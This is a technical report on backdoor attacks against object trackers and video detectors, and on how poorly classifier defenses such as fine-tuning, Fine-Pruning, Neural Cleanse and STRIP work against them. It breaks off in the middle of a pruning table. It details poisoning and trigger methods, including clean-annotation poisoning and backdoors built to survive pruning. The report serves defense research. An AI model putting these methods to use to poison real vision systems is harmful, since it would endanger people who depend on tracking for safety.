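# Why image-classifier backdoor defenses transfer poorly to trackers and video pipelines

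## How trackers and video detectors work, and what a backdoor in one does

A backdoor is a behavior hidden in a machine-learning model during training that stays inactive until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The trigger can be as simple as a small printed patch with a black-and-white pattern. Early work on these attacks dealt with image classifiers, which give one label per image, and most defenses date from that work. Trackers and video detectors produce boxes that mark where objects are, and these boxes persist and move from frame to frame. The first backdoor attack on an object tracker appeared in 2022, and researchers were still publishing new ones in 2026.

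Whether a classifier defense also works on a tracker depends a good deal on how the tracker computes a bounding box from pixels and what happens to that box afterwards.

### From template to box

A single-object tracker receives an object's box in the first frame and predicts that object's box in every later frame. It is class-agnostic, so it can follow any kind of object rather than only those on a fixed list of classes. Many of these trackers are Siamese networks, in which two matching branches each process one crop of the video. The first crop, called the template, shows the object to follow and usually comes from the first frame. The second, called the search region, is a larger crop from the current frame.

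Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *SiamRPN++*, described a Siamese tracker that most of the later attack papers use as a test case. It resizes the template to 127 by 127 pixels and the search region to 255 by 255. A backbone network turns each crop into a grid of features. The tracker then slides the template's grid across the search region's grid and computes how similar the two are at each position, an operation called cross-correlation. In its simplest form this is

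f(z, x) = φ(z) ⋆ φ(x) + b

where z is the template, x the search region, φ the backbone and b a constant offset. The result is a score map, high where the search region resembles the template. SiamRPN++ repeats the comparison with features from three depths of the backbone and adds the results with learned weights. A classification head scores candidate boxes as target or background, and a regression head adjusts their position and size.

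Many Siamese trackers also adjust the scores with a cosine window before picking the best candidate. The window is a fixed set of weights, highest at the center of the search region and lower toward the edges, and trackers use it because an object seldom moves far between two frames. *Towards Reliable Visual Object Tracking* (Cheng, 2023) uses SiamRPN++ settings that make the final score 0.58 times the network's score plus 0.42 times the window's value at that position. A candidate 50 pixels from the center of the crop then needs a raw score about 0.32 higher than a centered target's to be chosen.

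One-stream transformer trackers have no separate comparison step. OSTrack, the usual example, cuts the template and the search region into patches and passes them together through the same attention layers, which extract features and compare the two regions at the same time. Classification and regression heads follow, as in a Siamese tracker. The inputs are also similar, with a template crop and a search crop about twice as wide.

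### Each box sets the next search region

The search region is centered on the tracker's own previous box. Huang, Yu and colleagues, in *BadTrack*, give the geometry for SiamRPN++. For a target of width w and height h, the template is a square with side

√((w + p)(h + p)), where p = (w + h)/2

and the side of the search region is twice that. Take a target 60 pixels wide and 80 high. Then p is 70, the template side is √(130 × 150), or about 140 pixels, and the search side is about 279. The crop therefore reaches about 140 pixels from its center in each of the four directions. If the box drifts more than that horizontally or vertically, the target's center is no longer in view, and no score map computed from that crop can put a peak there.

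Errors in the predicted size also affect the next frame. If the predicted box shrinks to 30 by 40 pixels and the tracker computes its next crop from that size, the side of the search region falls to about 140 pixels, and a drift of 70 pixels is enough to lose the target's center. If the box instead doubles in width and height, the crop widens to about 559 pixels, and after resizing to 255 the real target is only 27 pixels wide in the network's input, down from 55.

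A tracker's wrong box on one frame changes the network's next input, whereas an image classifier's wrong label does not.

In a tracking-by-detection pipeline, a detector processes each full frame and returns boxes with class labels, which a separate step links into tracks. A typical linker extrapolates each existing track to the new frame, then matches the extrapolated boxes with new detections to maximize total overlap. Unmatched detections start new tracks, and a track that goes unmatched for a set number of frames ends. Because the detector receives the full frame each time, a bad box in one frame does not restrict the area it searches in the next. However, missed detections can accumulate in the linking step. If an object goes undetected for long enough, its track ends, and the object may return later under a new identity.

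### Who plants the backdoor

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical AI systems, divides backdoors in vision models into those planted by manipulating training and those planted by poisoning data. This division also applies to published backdoor attacks on trackers.

In a poison-only attack, the attacker alters the training data but not the training code. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes this as replacing the training set with a version that mixes clean and triggered examples; the poisoning ratio is the proportion of triggered to clean. The victim then trains the model as usual. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker trains the model and hands over the finished weights. *DETOUR* (2026), an attack on object detectors, is training-controlled. Its attacker is a malicious provider who chooses the architecture,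 trains the model and posts it online for others to download.

A defender may still have the training set after a poison-only attack, including the poisoned frames. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker could have used any loss function, and the defender may have only the weights to inspect.

The attacker's goal also changes with the task. A classifier backdoor usually has a target class, the label that every triggered image should receive. Detectors also have classes, but an attacker can make objects vanish as well, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists among the main types. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) describes a poison-only version in which the detector returns no box for a triggered image. A class-agnostic tracker has no target class, so the attacker tries to make it lose the object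 (an untargeted attack) or put the box in a chosen place (a targeted one).

### How to read the scores

Most tracker results are reported as two percentages, precision and success AUC. Precision is the share of frames in which the center of the predicted box lies within 20 pixels of the true center. Success is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. The success curve plots the share of frames whose IoU exceeds each threshold between 0 and 1, and the success AUC is the area under that curve.

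Precision and IoU can diverge. Shifting a box 60 pixels wide and 80 pixels tall sideways by 20 pixels, the precision limit, lowers its IoU with the original to 0.5. Doubling the box's width and height around the same center leaves precision perfect but lowers the IoU to 0.25. An attack that only enlarges boxes can therefore leave precision high.

The VOT benchmarks score trackers by expected average overlap (EAO), which ranges from 0 to 1, and restart the tracker whenever it loses the target. They also report a failure rate and accuracy, which counts only the frames tracked successfully. An attack can go unnoticed if only accuracy is reported. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests on VOT2018, the trigger cut a backdoored SiamRPN++ tracker's EAO from 0.368 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 0.602 to 0.520.

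Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for detectors. It summarizes the trade-off between finding every object and raising false alarms for each class, then averages the results over classes. AUROC, which is unrelated to success AUC, measures how well a defense's score separates backdoored cases from clean ones. It is the probability that a random backdoored case scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

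In this report, clean performance is a model's score on videos without the trigger, and attacked performance is its score on videos with the trigger. A successful defense raises attacked performance toward clean performance.

### Four attacks on trackers

In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022) first tried reusing a classifier attack. They added a trigger to some training frames and flipped the labels for the classification head, so that target became background and background became target. This worked on SiamFC, an early tracker with no other head. Its precision on OTB100, a benchmark of 100 videos, fell from 72.70 to 11.44 with the trigger in the first frame. On SiamFC++, which has two more heads, precision fell only from 79.71 to 77.51. Triggered and clean frames still had very similar features in the backbone, and the label flipping had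 barely disturbed the other heads. Attackers therefore ran into the difficulty of moving from classifiers to trackers before defenders did.

Their own attack, FSBA, works on the backbone directly. It is training-controlled. Training alternates between the ordinary tracking loss, which the attacker minimizes, and a feature loss, which the attacker maximizes:

L = d(φ(x), φ(x′)) + d(φ(z), φ(z′))

Here x′ and z′ are the search region and template with the trigger added, and d is the distance between two sets of features. The feature loss pushes triggered frames far from clean ones in feature space, which degrades every head because they all read those features. The trigger covered about 1% of the search area, and the attackers used 10% of the training data for the feature loss.

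With the trigger in the first frame only, FSBA cut the precision of SiamFC++ on OTB100 from 84.01 to 25.52. One frame is enough because the template comes from it and stays fixed, so every later comparison uses damaged features. With the trigger in the first 10% of frames, precision fell to 16.30. The backdoor also lowers some trackers' performance on untouched videos. SiamRPN++ scored 84.37 without the backdoor and 78.85 with it, a gap that a careful buyer might notice. Li and colleagues also printed the trigger, pasted it on a tablet and on a person, and filmed both with a phone; the backdoored tracker drew boxes much smaller than the objects.

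*TAT* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also presents a training-controlled attack, but this one aims to redirect the track. Cheng's thesis describes the method in full. The attacker places the same kind of trigger in both the template and the search region, then moves the "target here" label on the score map to the trigger's position. An extra loss term pulls the features of the two triggered crops together, so that the trigger in one matches the trigger in the other. A second batch of training examples, with the trigger only in the template and correct labels, keeps the tracker on the real object until a trigger appears in the scene. When tested with a triggered template and clean search regions, the tracker's precision was 81.6 with this batch and 52.7 without it.

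Cheng measures TAT's headline figures against the trigger's position, so a high score means a successful attack. On OTB100, the box of a backdoored SiamRPN++ landed within 20 pixels of the trigger 97.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for a clean tracker. On videos without the trigger, the backdoored and clean trackers scored almost the same, at 85.2 and 85.7. A backdoored STARK, which is a transformer-based tracker, followed the trigger 99.8% of the time.

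Those tests placed the trigger 40 pixels from the center of the search crop. At 80 pixels the rate fell to 40.2%, because the cosine window penalizes anything far from the last box. Once the box has moved onto the trigger, the same window helps the attacker, since the trigger is now at the center and the real object is penalized.

BadTrack (2023), the first poison-only attack on trackers, exploits how they label training examples. During training, a tracker draws many examples from each search region and labels those that overlap the target well as positive and the rest as background. Huang and colleagues put a small checkerboard patch in the part of the search region outside the template crop. They left the box annotations unchanged, so someone checking the dataset by hand would find every box correctly placed. For the 60 by 80 target above, the patch would be about 10 pixels wide and would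 sit about 105 pixels above, below, left or right of the target's center. That position keeps it out of the template, and nearly every training example that contains it is labeled background. The tracker therefore learns to associate the patch with background, without any change to the training code.

At test time the attacker moves the patch onto the target in every frame after the first, and the tracker scores the target as background. With 10% of the training frames poisoned, OSTrack's success AUC on LaSOT, a benchmark of long videos, fell from 68.85 to 17.49. Clean trackers lose only a few points when the same trigger appears (last column below), so the drop can't be explained by the patch just hiding the object.

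| Attack and tracker | Test set and score | Backdoored tracker, clean videos | Backdoored tracker, triggered videos | Clean tracker, triggered videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSBA on SiamFC++ (trigger in first frame only) | OTB100, precision | 84.01 | 25.52 | 80.89 |
| FSBA on SiamRPN++ (trigger in first frame only) | OTB100, precision | 78.85 | 19.78 | 82.78 |
| BadTrack on OSTrack | LaSOT, success AUC | 68.85 | 17.49 | 67.48 |
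| BadTrack on SiamRPN++ | LaSOT, success AUC | 49.25 | 19.51 | 44.83 |
| BadTrack on DiMP | LaSOT, success AUC | 54.40 | 49.56 | 54.67 |

BadTrack had little effect on DiMP, the exception in the table. The attack depends on the tracker dividing frames into a small template and a larger search region, which DiMP does not do. DiMP takes in several frames and keeps adjusting its model of the target while it runs. Huang and colleagues also tried a variant with falsified boxes, which was stronger against SiamRPN++, with an attacked AUC of 7.24, but had almost no effect on OSTrack.

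Newer poison-only attacks try to overcome these limits. *TSBA* (Zhang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) poisons in two stages and attaches triggers to both the object region and a chosen part of the background. It also optimizes the trigger pattern, where BadTrack used a fixed one. Zhang and colleagues report large performance drops on Siamese trackers, transformers and trackers that use temporal information. A static background patch had seemed weakest against this last group, so DiMP's resistance in 2023 is weak evidence that using several frames protects a tracker.

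### What the boxes do under attack

For a defense that monitors the output, how the tracker fails matters more than its average score. Li and colleagues sorted the behavior of SiamFC++ under FSBA, with the trigger in the first frame, into several patterns. In some videos, the attack fails and the box stays on the target. In others, the box jumps to a different object, grows much larger than the target, or shrinks to a fraction of the target's size. Sometimes it moves to the wrong object and later returns to the target, most likely because the target happened to move back under the box.

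OSTrack under BadTrack behaves a little differently, since the trigger is on the target the whole time. The box usually slides off the target. If a similar object is nearby, such as another car in a race, the box tends to settle on that object. The box may also cover only the half of the target without the patch. Against a very plain background, the tracker often stays on the target, because the patched target still resembles the template more than an empty surface does.

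In *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can finely control a tracker's box by poisoning training data alone. They made the box grow or shrink, follow a chosen path, or do both together. In one test of enlarging the box on SiamFC++, with videos from the GOT10K tracking benchmark, their measure of box size reached 1.78, compared with 1.07 for a clean tracker on the same videos. A box that expands or drifts steadily is harder to tell from real motion than one that jumps across the frame.

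Huang and colleagues found that once the trigger is gone, a tracker will probably find its target again if the search region, the crop around its last box, still contains the target. For the 60 by 80 target, the tracker can still recover after its box has drifted 100 pixels sideways. If the box has settled on another car 300 pixels away, the target is outside the crop, and the tracker can find it again only if the two cars come close together.

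## What the classifier defenses do, and what they assume

Most attempts to defend trackers start from four methods built for image classifiers. Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning try to repair a suspect model. Neural Cleanse searches a model for a hidden trigger. STRIP leaves the model unchanged and checks each input as it arrives.

The defenses' results on classifiers provide a baseline for their results on trackers. If a defense already fails against a strong attack on a classifier, the change of task can't fully explain its failure against a similar attack on a tracker. The usual measure for classifiers is the attack success rate, the share of triggered images to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label.

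### Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a small set of clean, correctly labeled images, often 5% of the original training data. The defender hopes the weights will move away from the backdoor while the clean images keep accuracy up.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explained why this can fail. Backdoored networks often contain channels that respond to the trigger and stay silent on clean images. In the networks they studied, a channel's output is

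a = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the channel's input, w its weights and b a constant. If w·x + b is negative for every clean image, the output is always zero and so is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. Training on clean images then leaves those weights exactly as the attacker set them.

Fine-Pruning removes the silent channels before fine-tuning:

1. Run clean validation images through the model and record each channel's average activation in the last convolutional layer.
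2. Remove channels one at a time, quietest first, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy has dropped by a set amount, about 4% in Liu and colleagues' tests.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images.

The first channels removed respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so removing them changes nothing. The backdoor channels are removed next, and attack success falls sharply. In the three networks tested, this drop came after 68% to 82% of the channels had been removed. A defender without triggered images can't measure the drop, so the stopping rule has to rely on clean accuracy.

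An attacker who expects pruning can build a backdoor that survives it. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, pruned the channels that clean images rarely activate, and trained the backdoor into the remaining channels. They then restored the pruned channels with lower biases so they stayed inactive. Pruning this network removes only the restored channels and leaves the backdoor in place. But the backdoor now shares channels with ordinary recognition, so clean images activate those channels and fine-tuning can change their weights.

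| Network and attack | Attack success, no defense (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After Fine-Pruning (%) | After Fine-Pruning, pruning-aware attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, targeted | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits, targeted | 77 | 43.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, untargeted | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 | 36.6 |

Fine-Pruning did worst on the traffic-sign network, which was Faster R-CNN, an object detector. This may not reflect poor transfer, because the attack on that network was also the only untargeted one, so any wrong sign counted as a success. The experiment can't separate the effect of the detector from the effect of the attacker's goal. The scores also covered only the signs' classes, not their boxes.

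### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut to one label. Getting a model to label pictures of every other class "airplane" normally takes a large change to the image, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor with "airplane" as its target.

The method therefore looks for the smallest patch that works. As Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, write it out, the search has two unknowns, a pattern t and a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. It minimizes

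L(M((1 − m)·x + m·t), y) + σ·Σm

over a set of clean images x. M is the model, y the label under test and L the classification loss. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern and a value of 0 leaves it alone. The first term rewards patterns that produce label y, and the second penalizes large masks. The weight σ starts small, so that the search finds some pattern that works, and then grows to shrink the mask.

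The defender repeats this once for each label and compares the mask sizes. *BELT* gives the test:

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. *BELT* (2023) reports that an index above 2 means the model is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. If ten labels give mask sizes of 20, 88, 92, 95, 98, 102, 104, 107, 110 and 115, the median is 100 and the MAD is 7.5. The index for the smallest mask is then 80 / (1.4826 × 7.5), or about 7.2, so the defender would suspect its label. The defender can repair the model by fine-tuning it on clean images that are stamped with the recovered pattern but keep their correct labels.

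The search doesn't always recover the attacker's trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes cases in which the search got stuck on a poor solution, and one on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) in which the recovered pattern looked like an airplane. The search can also find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class that nobody poisoned. Because a working pattern is weak evidence of a backdoor, the defense has to rely entirely on the mask sizes.

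### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned the reliability of triggers against the attacker. Their method copies the incoming image N times and blends each copy with a different clean image. It then runs all the copies through the model and computes the entropy of each prediction,

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. A picture of a cat blended with pictures of trucks, ships and frogs confuses a clean classifier, so the average entropy is fairly high. If the image carries a trigger that survives the blending, the model gives the attacker's label with near certainty every time, and the entropy is close to zero.

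The defender chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold from clean images alone. In one CIFAR-10 test, the entropies of clean images averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a false-alarm rate of 1% put the threshold at 0.28. The highest entropy among 2,000 triggered images was below 10⁻⁸. At that false-alarm rate, STRIP missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square trigger, but no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. On GTSRB, ten copies were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the prediction itself.

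STRIP depends on a trigger that works on any image. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor whose trigger made the model label images from seven CIFAR-10 classes "horse" 98.2% of the time, but did so for only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Entropies for clean and triggered images still differed, but the team concluded that a defender without triggered examples would probably miss such an attack.

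### How well they work on classifiers

The original tests were small, and the defenses have done worse in later benchmarks. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran 11,492 pairings of attack and defense on four datasets. Most defenses easily removed BadNets, the classic attack with a small visible patch. They did much worse against Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and most did worse on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes.

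Light poisoning can be harder to repair than heavy poisoning. As the share of poisoned training data rose from 0.1% to 10%, attack success after fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning or repair with Neural Cleanse first increased and then fell steeply. Wu and colleagues examined fine-tuning and found that with 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the repair images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and changed the model only slightly. With 10% poisoned, the model classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more.

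Wu and colleagues also checked whether repaired models gave triggered images their correct labels. Repair often removed the attacker's label without restoring the correct one, and the gap between the two rates widened as the number of classes grew. This matters more for a tracker, because a box that no longer goes where the attacker wants may still be far from the object.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that 73% of the defenses had been tested only on easy datasets, CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST. They then ran more than 3,000 experiments. Of the repair and filtering defenses they compared on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and over a million images, only Metasift kept accuracy high and attack success near zero. Metasift works on the data before training. In a separate test on smaller datasets, Neural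 Cleanse and two related detectors caught BadNets but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels of poisoned images correct. The experiments used each defense's default settings, so the results probably understate what some of the defenses can do.

Newer results also show a defense failing against an attack that keeps the labels correct. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used Neural Cleanse to repair CIFAR-10 classifiers after eight different attacks. Average attack success fell from 99.6% to 28.1%. It fell to 1.4% for BadNets but stayed at 99.6% for SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to images without changing their correct labels. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to overlap between the features the model uses for the backdoor and those it uses for its normal task.

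Attackers have also designed backdoors to evade each method. Fine-Pruning could not remove the backdoor in *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) without also lowering clean accuracy, and the backdoored model's entropies under STRIP looked like those of clean models. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse, restricted to small masks, on a backdoored vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The most suspicious label was "pencil sharpener", which was not the attacker's target, and the recovered pattern worked on 0.03% of images.

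A repair that looks successful may still leave much of the backdoor in place. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took repaired classifiers with low attack success and trained them for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. Attack success returned to about 82% on average in models repaired with ANP, a newer pruning method, and to about 85% in those repaired with FST, a newer form of fine-tuning. Clean models given the same training did not pick up the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept some of it. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) supports this conclusion by showing that neurons tied to the backdoor still responded strongly in defended models.

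The problem persists in 2026. Zhu and colleagues repeated the retraining test with ten attacks. Retraining raised average attack success from 17.1% to 51.4% in models defended with ANP, and from 10.8% to 77.7% in models defended with SAU, which trains the model on adversarially altered images. With their own method, BI-BAU, attack success after retraining was 12.5%, close to the 10.0% they got by repairing the model with the attacker's real triggered images. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests Fine-Pruning itself, though on a model that takes both images and text, and as few as 50 poisoned examples brought the backdoor back.

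Training a new model may not remove a backdoor if the new model learns from the old one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, built a backdoor around patterns that already occur in ordinary images. When a new model learned to copy the backdoored one on clean data, the attack still worked more than 96% of the time.

BadNets is probably too easy to defend against to serve as a control for the tracker attacks. FSBA and BadTrack also use small fixed patches, which these defenses handle best, but both are harder to defend against in other ways. BadTrack leaves every box annotation correct, which makes it more like SIG or Narcissus, and FSBA's attacker runs the training and can shape the features directly. If a defense beats BadNets on CIFAR-10 but fails against BadTrack, the failure may therefore be due to the harder attack as well as the different task.

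### Five assumptions

Apart from these weaknesses, the defenses make assumptions that hold for most classifiers but often fail for trackers and detectors. Some of these assumptions come only from a defense's objective or score, which a defender could replace, but others are essential to how the defense works.

| Assumption | Defenses that need it | Can a new objective or score replace it? |
|---|---|---|
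| The backdoor has a target label | Neural Cleanse, STRIP | Yes for the search in Neural Cleanse, no for its outlier test |
| Each input has one output | Neural Cleanse, STRIP | Mostly, by scoring matched boxes |
| The trigger takes effect at once | Neural Cleanse, STRIP | Yes, by testing whole sequences, at a higher cost |
| Frames are independent | STRIP, when it sets its threshold | Yes, by setting the threshold on videos |
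| Backdoor units are separate from task units | The pruning step of Fine-Pruning | No |

### Counting the labels

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, so a ten-class classifier needs 10. That is enough if the trigger works on images of every class. Some backdoors affect only one victim class, and a search for a pattern that works on every class tends to miss them. *BEAGLE* (Cheng and colleagues) tested scanners on 20 backdoored and 20 clean classifiers for each type of attack. Neural Cleanse sorted 88% of them correctly when the patch worked on every class, but only 53%, about chance, when the patch worked on one class. ABS, a related scanner that checks each pair of labels, sorted 83% correctly for the single-class attacks.

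Checking every pair of victim and target classes takes a long time for a detector. Ten classes give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, and an 80-class detector has 80 × 79 = 6,320. If the attacker may also make objects of any class vanish, there are 80 more possibilities, for a total of 6,400. At one minute per search, the original 10 searches take ten minutes and these 6,400 take about four and a half days. This total excludes attacks that move or resize a box. Allowing ten displacements for each of the 6,320 pairs would add 63,200 searches.

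A class-agnostic tracker has the opposite problem, since it has no list of labels to go through. The nearest equivalent is the pair of labels in its classification head, target and background. But the outlier test can't work with two labels, because their mask sizes are always equally far from the median. The anomaly index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold of 2.

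A defender could search without a label by looking for a small patch that moves the tracker's box as far as possible from the correct one. Zhu and colleagues made a similar change for classifiers. One version of their defense, BI-BAU, creates altered images that push the model toward a known target label, and another only pushes it away from the correct label. The version without a target did slightly better, with average attack success of 1.4% across eight attacks, compared with 4.8% for the targeted version. It lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 percentage points.

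Deciding whether a tracker has a backdoor is harder than repairing it. A search without labels produces only one mask size, so there are no sizes from other labels to compare it with. Small patterns can fool clean models too, so the defender would need to compare that size with those from a set of trackers known to be clean, ideally with the same architecture, instead of looking for an outlier among labels.

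STRIP also assumes that the backdoor has a target label. The entropy it measures is low for a triggered input because all the blended copies receive the same label. An untargeted backdoor, such as the one in Liu and colleagues' traffic-sign test, can give different wrong labels to different copies.

### Many outputs, and outputs that should stay put

According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, an attacker can change a detector's prediction for one object and leave the rest intact. If a street scene contains twelve cars and the trigger affects one, STRIP would have twelve sets of class probabilities, and averaging them could hide the affected one. STRIP's blending also adds objects from the second image and can make some of the original boxes disappear, so the defender has to match boxes across the copies before measuring anything. Neural Cleanse similarly needs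 a loss for each object instead of each image.

Those are changes to the score, but a single-object tracker raises a deeper difficulty. STRIP assumes that normal outputs vary when the input changes, so it treats stable output as evidence of a trigger. If a truck covers half the cat, a classifier's answer should change, but a good tracker should keep its box on the cat for as long as it can still distinguish it.

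The cosine window, which favors candidates near the center of the search region, makes this worse. If blending flattens the network's scores, the window determines which candidate is selected, and the box lands near the center in every blended copy. Clean frames could then look more suspicious than triggered ones. A defender might flag unusually unstable boxes instead, but the right choice depends on the attack, because TAT's trigger holds the box in place while BadTrack's pushes it away.

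### Effects that come later

Neural Cleanse and STRIP both run a trigger through the model and examine the immediate output. When FSBA's trigger appears only in the first frame, STRIP has no output to measure for that frame, because the user supplies the bounding box. The later search regions are clean, and blending other images into them does not change the template, which contains the trigger.

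A defender could instead alter the template and rerun the tracker on the frames that follow, which might catch this attack. Checking one starting frame with ten altered templates, each tested on 20 frames, would take 200 extra runs of the tracker.

Slow attacks cause a similar problem for Neural Cleanse. With the 60 by 80 target used earlier, a trigger that moves the box by 5 pixels per frame needs 28 frames to put a stationary target's center outside the search region. Searching one frame at a time reveals only a 5-pixel error, which is easy to mistake for normal inaccuracy. The objective would have to add up errors over the whole sequence. This is possible, but the defender would need an approximation, because each new crop depends on which box scores highest and ordinary gradients don't pass through that selection.

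Defenses built for separate photographs can also raise too many false alarms on video. At 30 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate comes to 18 a minute. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut the rate to one in a million if frames were independent, but neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a single blurred stretch can set off dozens of alarms together. The defender can fix much of this by setting the threshold on whole clean videos, provided that they resemble the ones the tracker will process.

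### Where the backdoor sits in the network

Pruning works only if the backdoor uses channels that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. The pruning-aware attack broke that assumption on classifiers in 2018, and it is also doubtful for trackers. Trackers treat BadTrack's patch as background, which they have to recognize in every clean frame, so the channels it uses are unlikely to be inactive. FSBA's feature loss covers the backbone's whole output and does not confine the change to inactive channels.

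Fine-Pruning also depends on the network's architecture. It removes channels from the last convolutional layer, but SiamRPN++ compares features from three depths of its backbone, and a backdoor could act through the other two. Pruning all three would remove more of the features the tracker uses to recognize its target. OSTrack relies on attention layers, whereas Fine-Pruning tested only convolutional networks whose units can output exactly zero. A defender can rank units in some other way, but no ranking will separate the backdoor from normal tracking if the attacker has trained both into the same units.

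Replacing one assumption can also bring in another. Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels, so it does poorly on triggers such as color filters and slight warping. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) removed that limit by searching over transformations of the image as well as patches, and the triggers it recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average. To keep the wider search from finding changes that would fool any model, it required the backdoor's activations to be separable from the normal ones, an assumption that attacks like SIG and Narcissus put in doubt.

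Fine-tuning needs the fewest changes to work on trackers. It uses the tracker's ordinary training loss and some annotated clean video, and it doesn't require a target label or a backdoor confined to separate units. Overlap between the backdoor and the normal task helps, because clean frames then produce gradients for the weights the backdoor uses. Fine-tuning should have the same main weakness on trackers as on classifiers: it has little to correct if the tracker already follows its targets accurately on the repair videos.

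## Fine-tuning and pruning tried on backdoored trackers

Most of the evidence on repairing backdoored trackers comes from the papers that introduce the attacks. These papers usually include a short test of a few defenses on their own backdoored models, mostly fine-tuning and pruning, which need almost no changes to run on a tracker.

### Fine-tuning

In 2022, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a SiamFC++ tracker carrying their FSBA backdoor for 20 epochs. They used 5% or 10% clean samples, taken either from the tracker's original training datasets or from GOT10K, which it had not seen. Before fine-tuning, the tracker's precision on OTB100 was 58.5 points lower on videos with the trigger in the first frame than on clean ones. Fine-tuning closed less than a third of that gap in all four cases, leaving more than 40 points.

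This fine-tuning updated the heads and the later stages of the backbone but left the early convolutional layers frozen. Freezing them probably did little to limit the repair, because Li and colleagues had frozen the same layers when they planted the backdoor, so most of it should lie in layers that fine-tuning could change.

Li and colleagues' choice of tracker may matter more. They tested fine-tuning only on SiamFC++, where planting the backdoor had reduced clean precision by only 0.4 points, compared with 5.5 for SiamRPN++. If fine-tuning works by correcting errors on clean inputs, as the classifier results suggest, there would have been more to correct in SiamRPN++, so SiamFC++ may be the harder case.

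Huang and colleagues had more success in 2023 with a SiamRPN++ tracker backdoored with BadTrack. They fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 5% of the clean training data and tested it on VOT2018. EAO on triggered videos rose from 0.075 to about 0.2. The tracker had scored 0.368 on clean videos, so fine-tuning closed roughly 43% of the gap.

They then repeated the repair with all the clean training data, again for 20 epochs. Performance under attack still did not recover fully, and clean performance fell, which they attribute to overfitting. Training SiamRPN++ from scratch also takes 20 epochs, and a clean tracker scores 0.334 with the trigger in view, so a defender with that much clean data would do better to train a new tracker.

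Fine-tuning did even less for a detector. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) built a poison-only attack that makes a detector miss any object with a small white patch on it. They fine-tuned a backdoored Faster R-CNN on 10% of the clean test images from COCO, a standard detection dataset, at the learning rate used in training. Its mAP on triggered images was 10.6 before fine-tuning and still below 15 afterward, compared with 35.2 for a clean Faster R-CNN on the same images. Fine-tuning on test images should, if anything, have made the repair look more effective than it was.

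Similarly, *Detector Collapse* (2024), which describes a scene-level attack, reports that a backdoored YOLOv5 detector stayed below 13% mAP on triggered COCO images after fine-tuning.

| Attack and model | Clean data for the repair | Attacked score before | Attacked score after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSBA on SiamFC++ (precision, OTB100) | 5% or 10% | 25.52 | more than 40 points below clean | under 32% |
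| BadTrack on SiamRPN++ (EAO, VOT2018) | 5% | 0.075 | about 0.2 | about 43% |
| Luo and colleagues' attack on Faster R-CNN (mAP, COCO) | 10% of test images | 10.6 | below 15 | under 17% |

The last column measures each gap from the model's clean performance before the repair. The rows show that fine-tuning had some effect on both trackers, but they use different scores, so they don't show that BadTrack is easier to remove than FSBA.

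### Pruning

Li and colleagues also pruned the SiamFC++ tracker. They used 5% of the clean training samples to find and remove the least active channels in the last layers of the backbone. The table shows precision on OTB100, again with the trigger in the first frame. The last column is the clean precision lost divided by the attacked precision gained.

| Channels removed | Clean precision | Attacked precision | Clean points lost per attacked point gained |
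|---|---|---|---|
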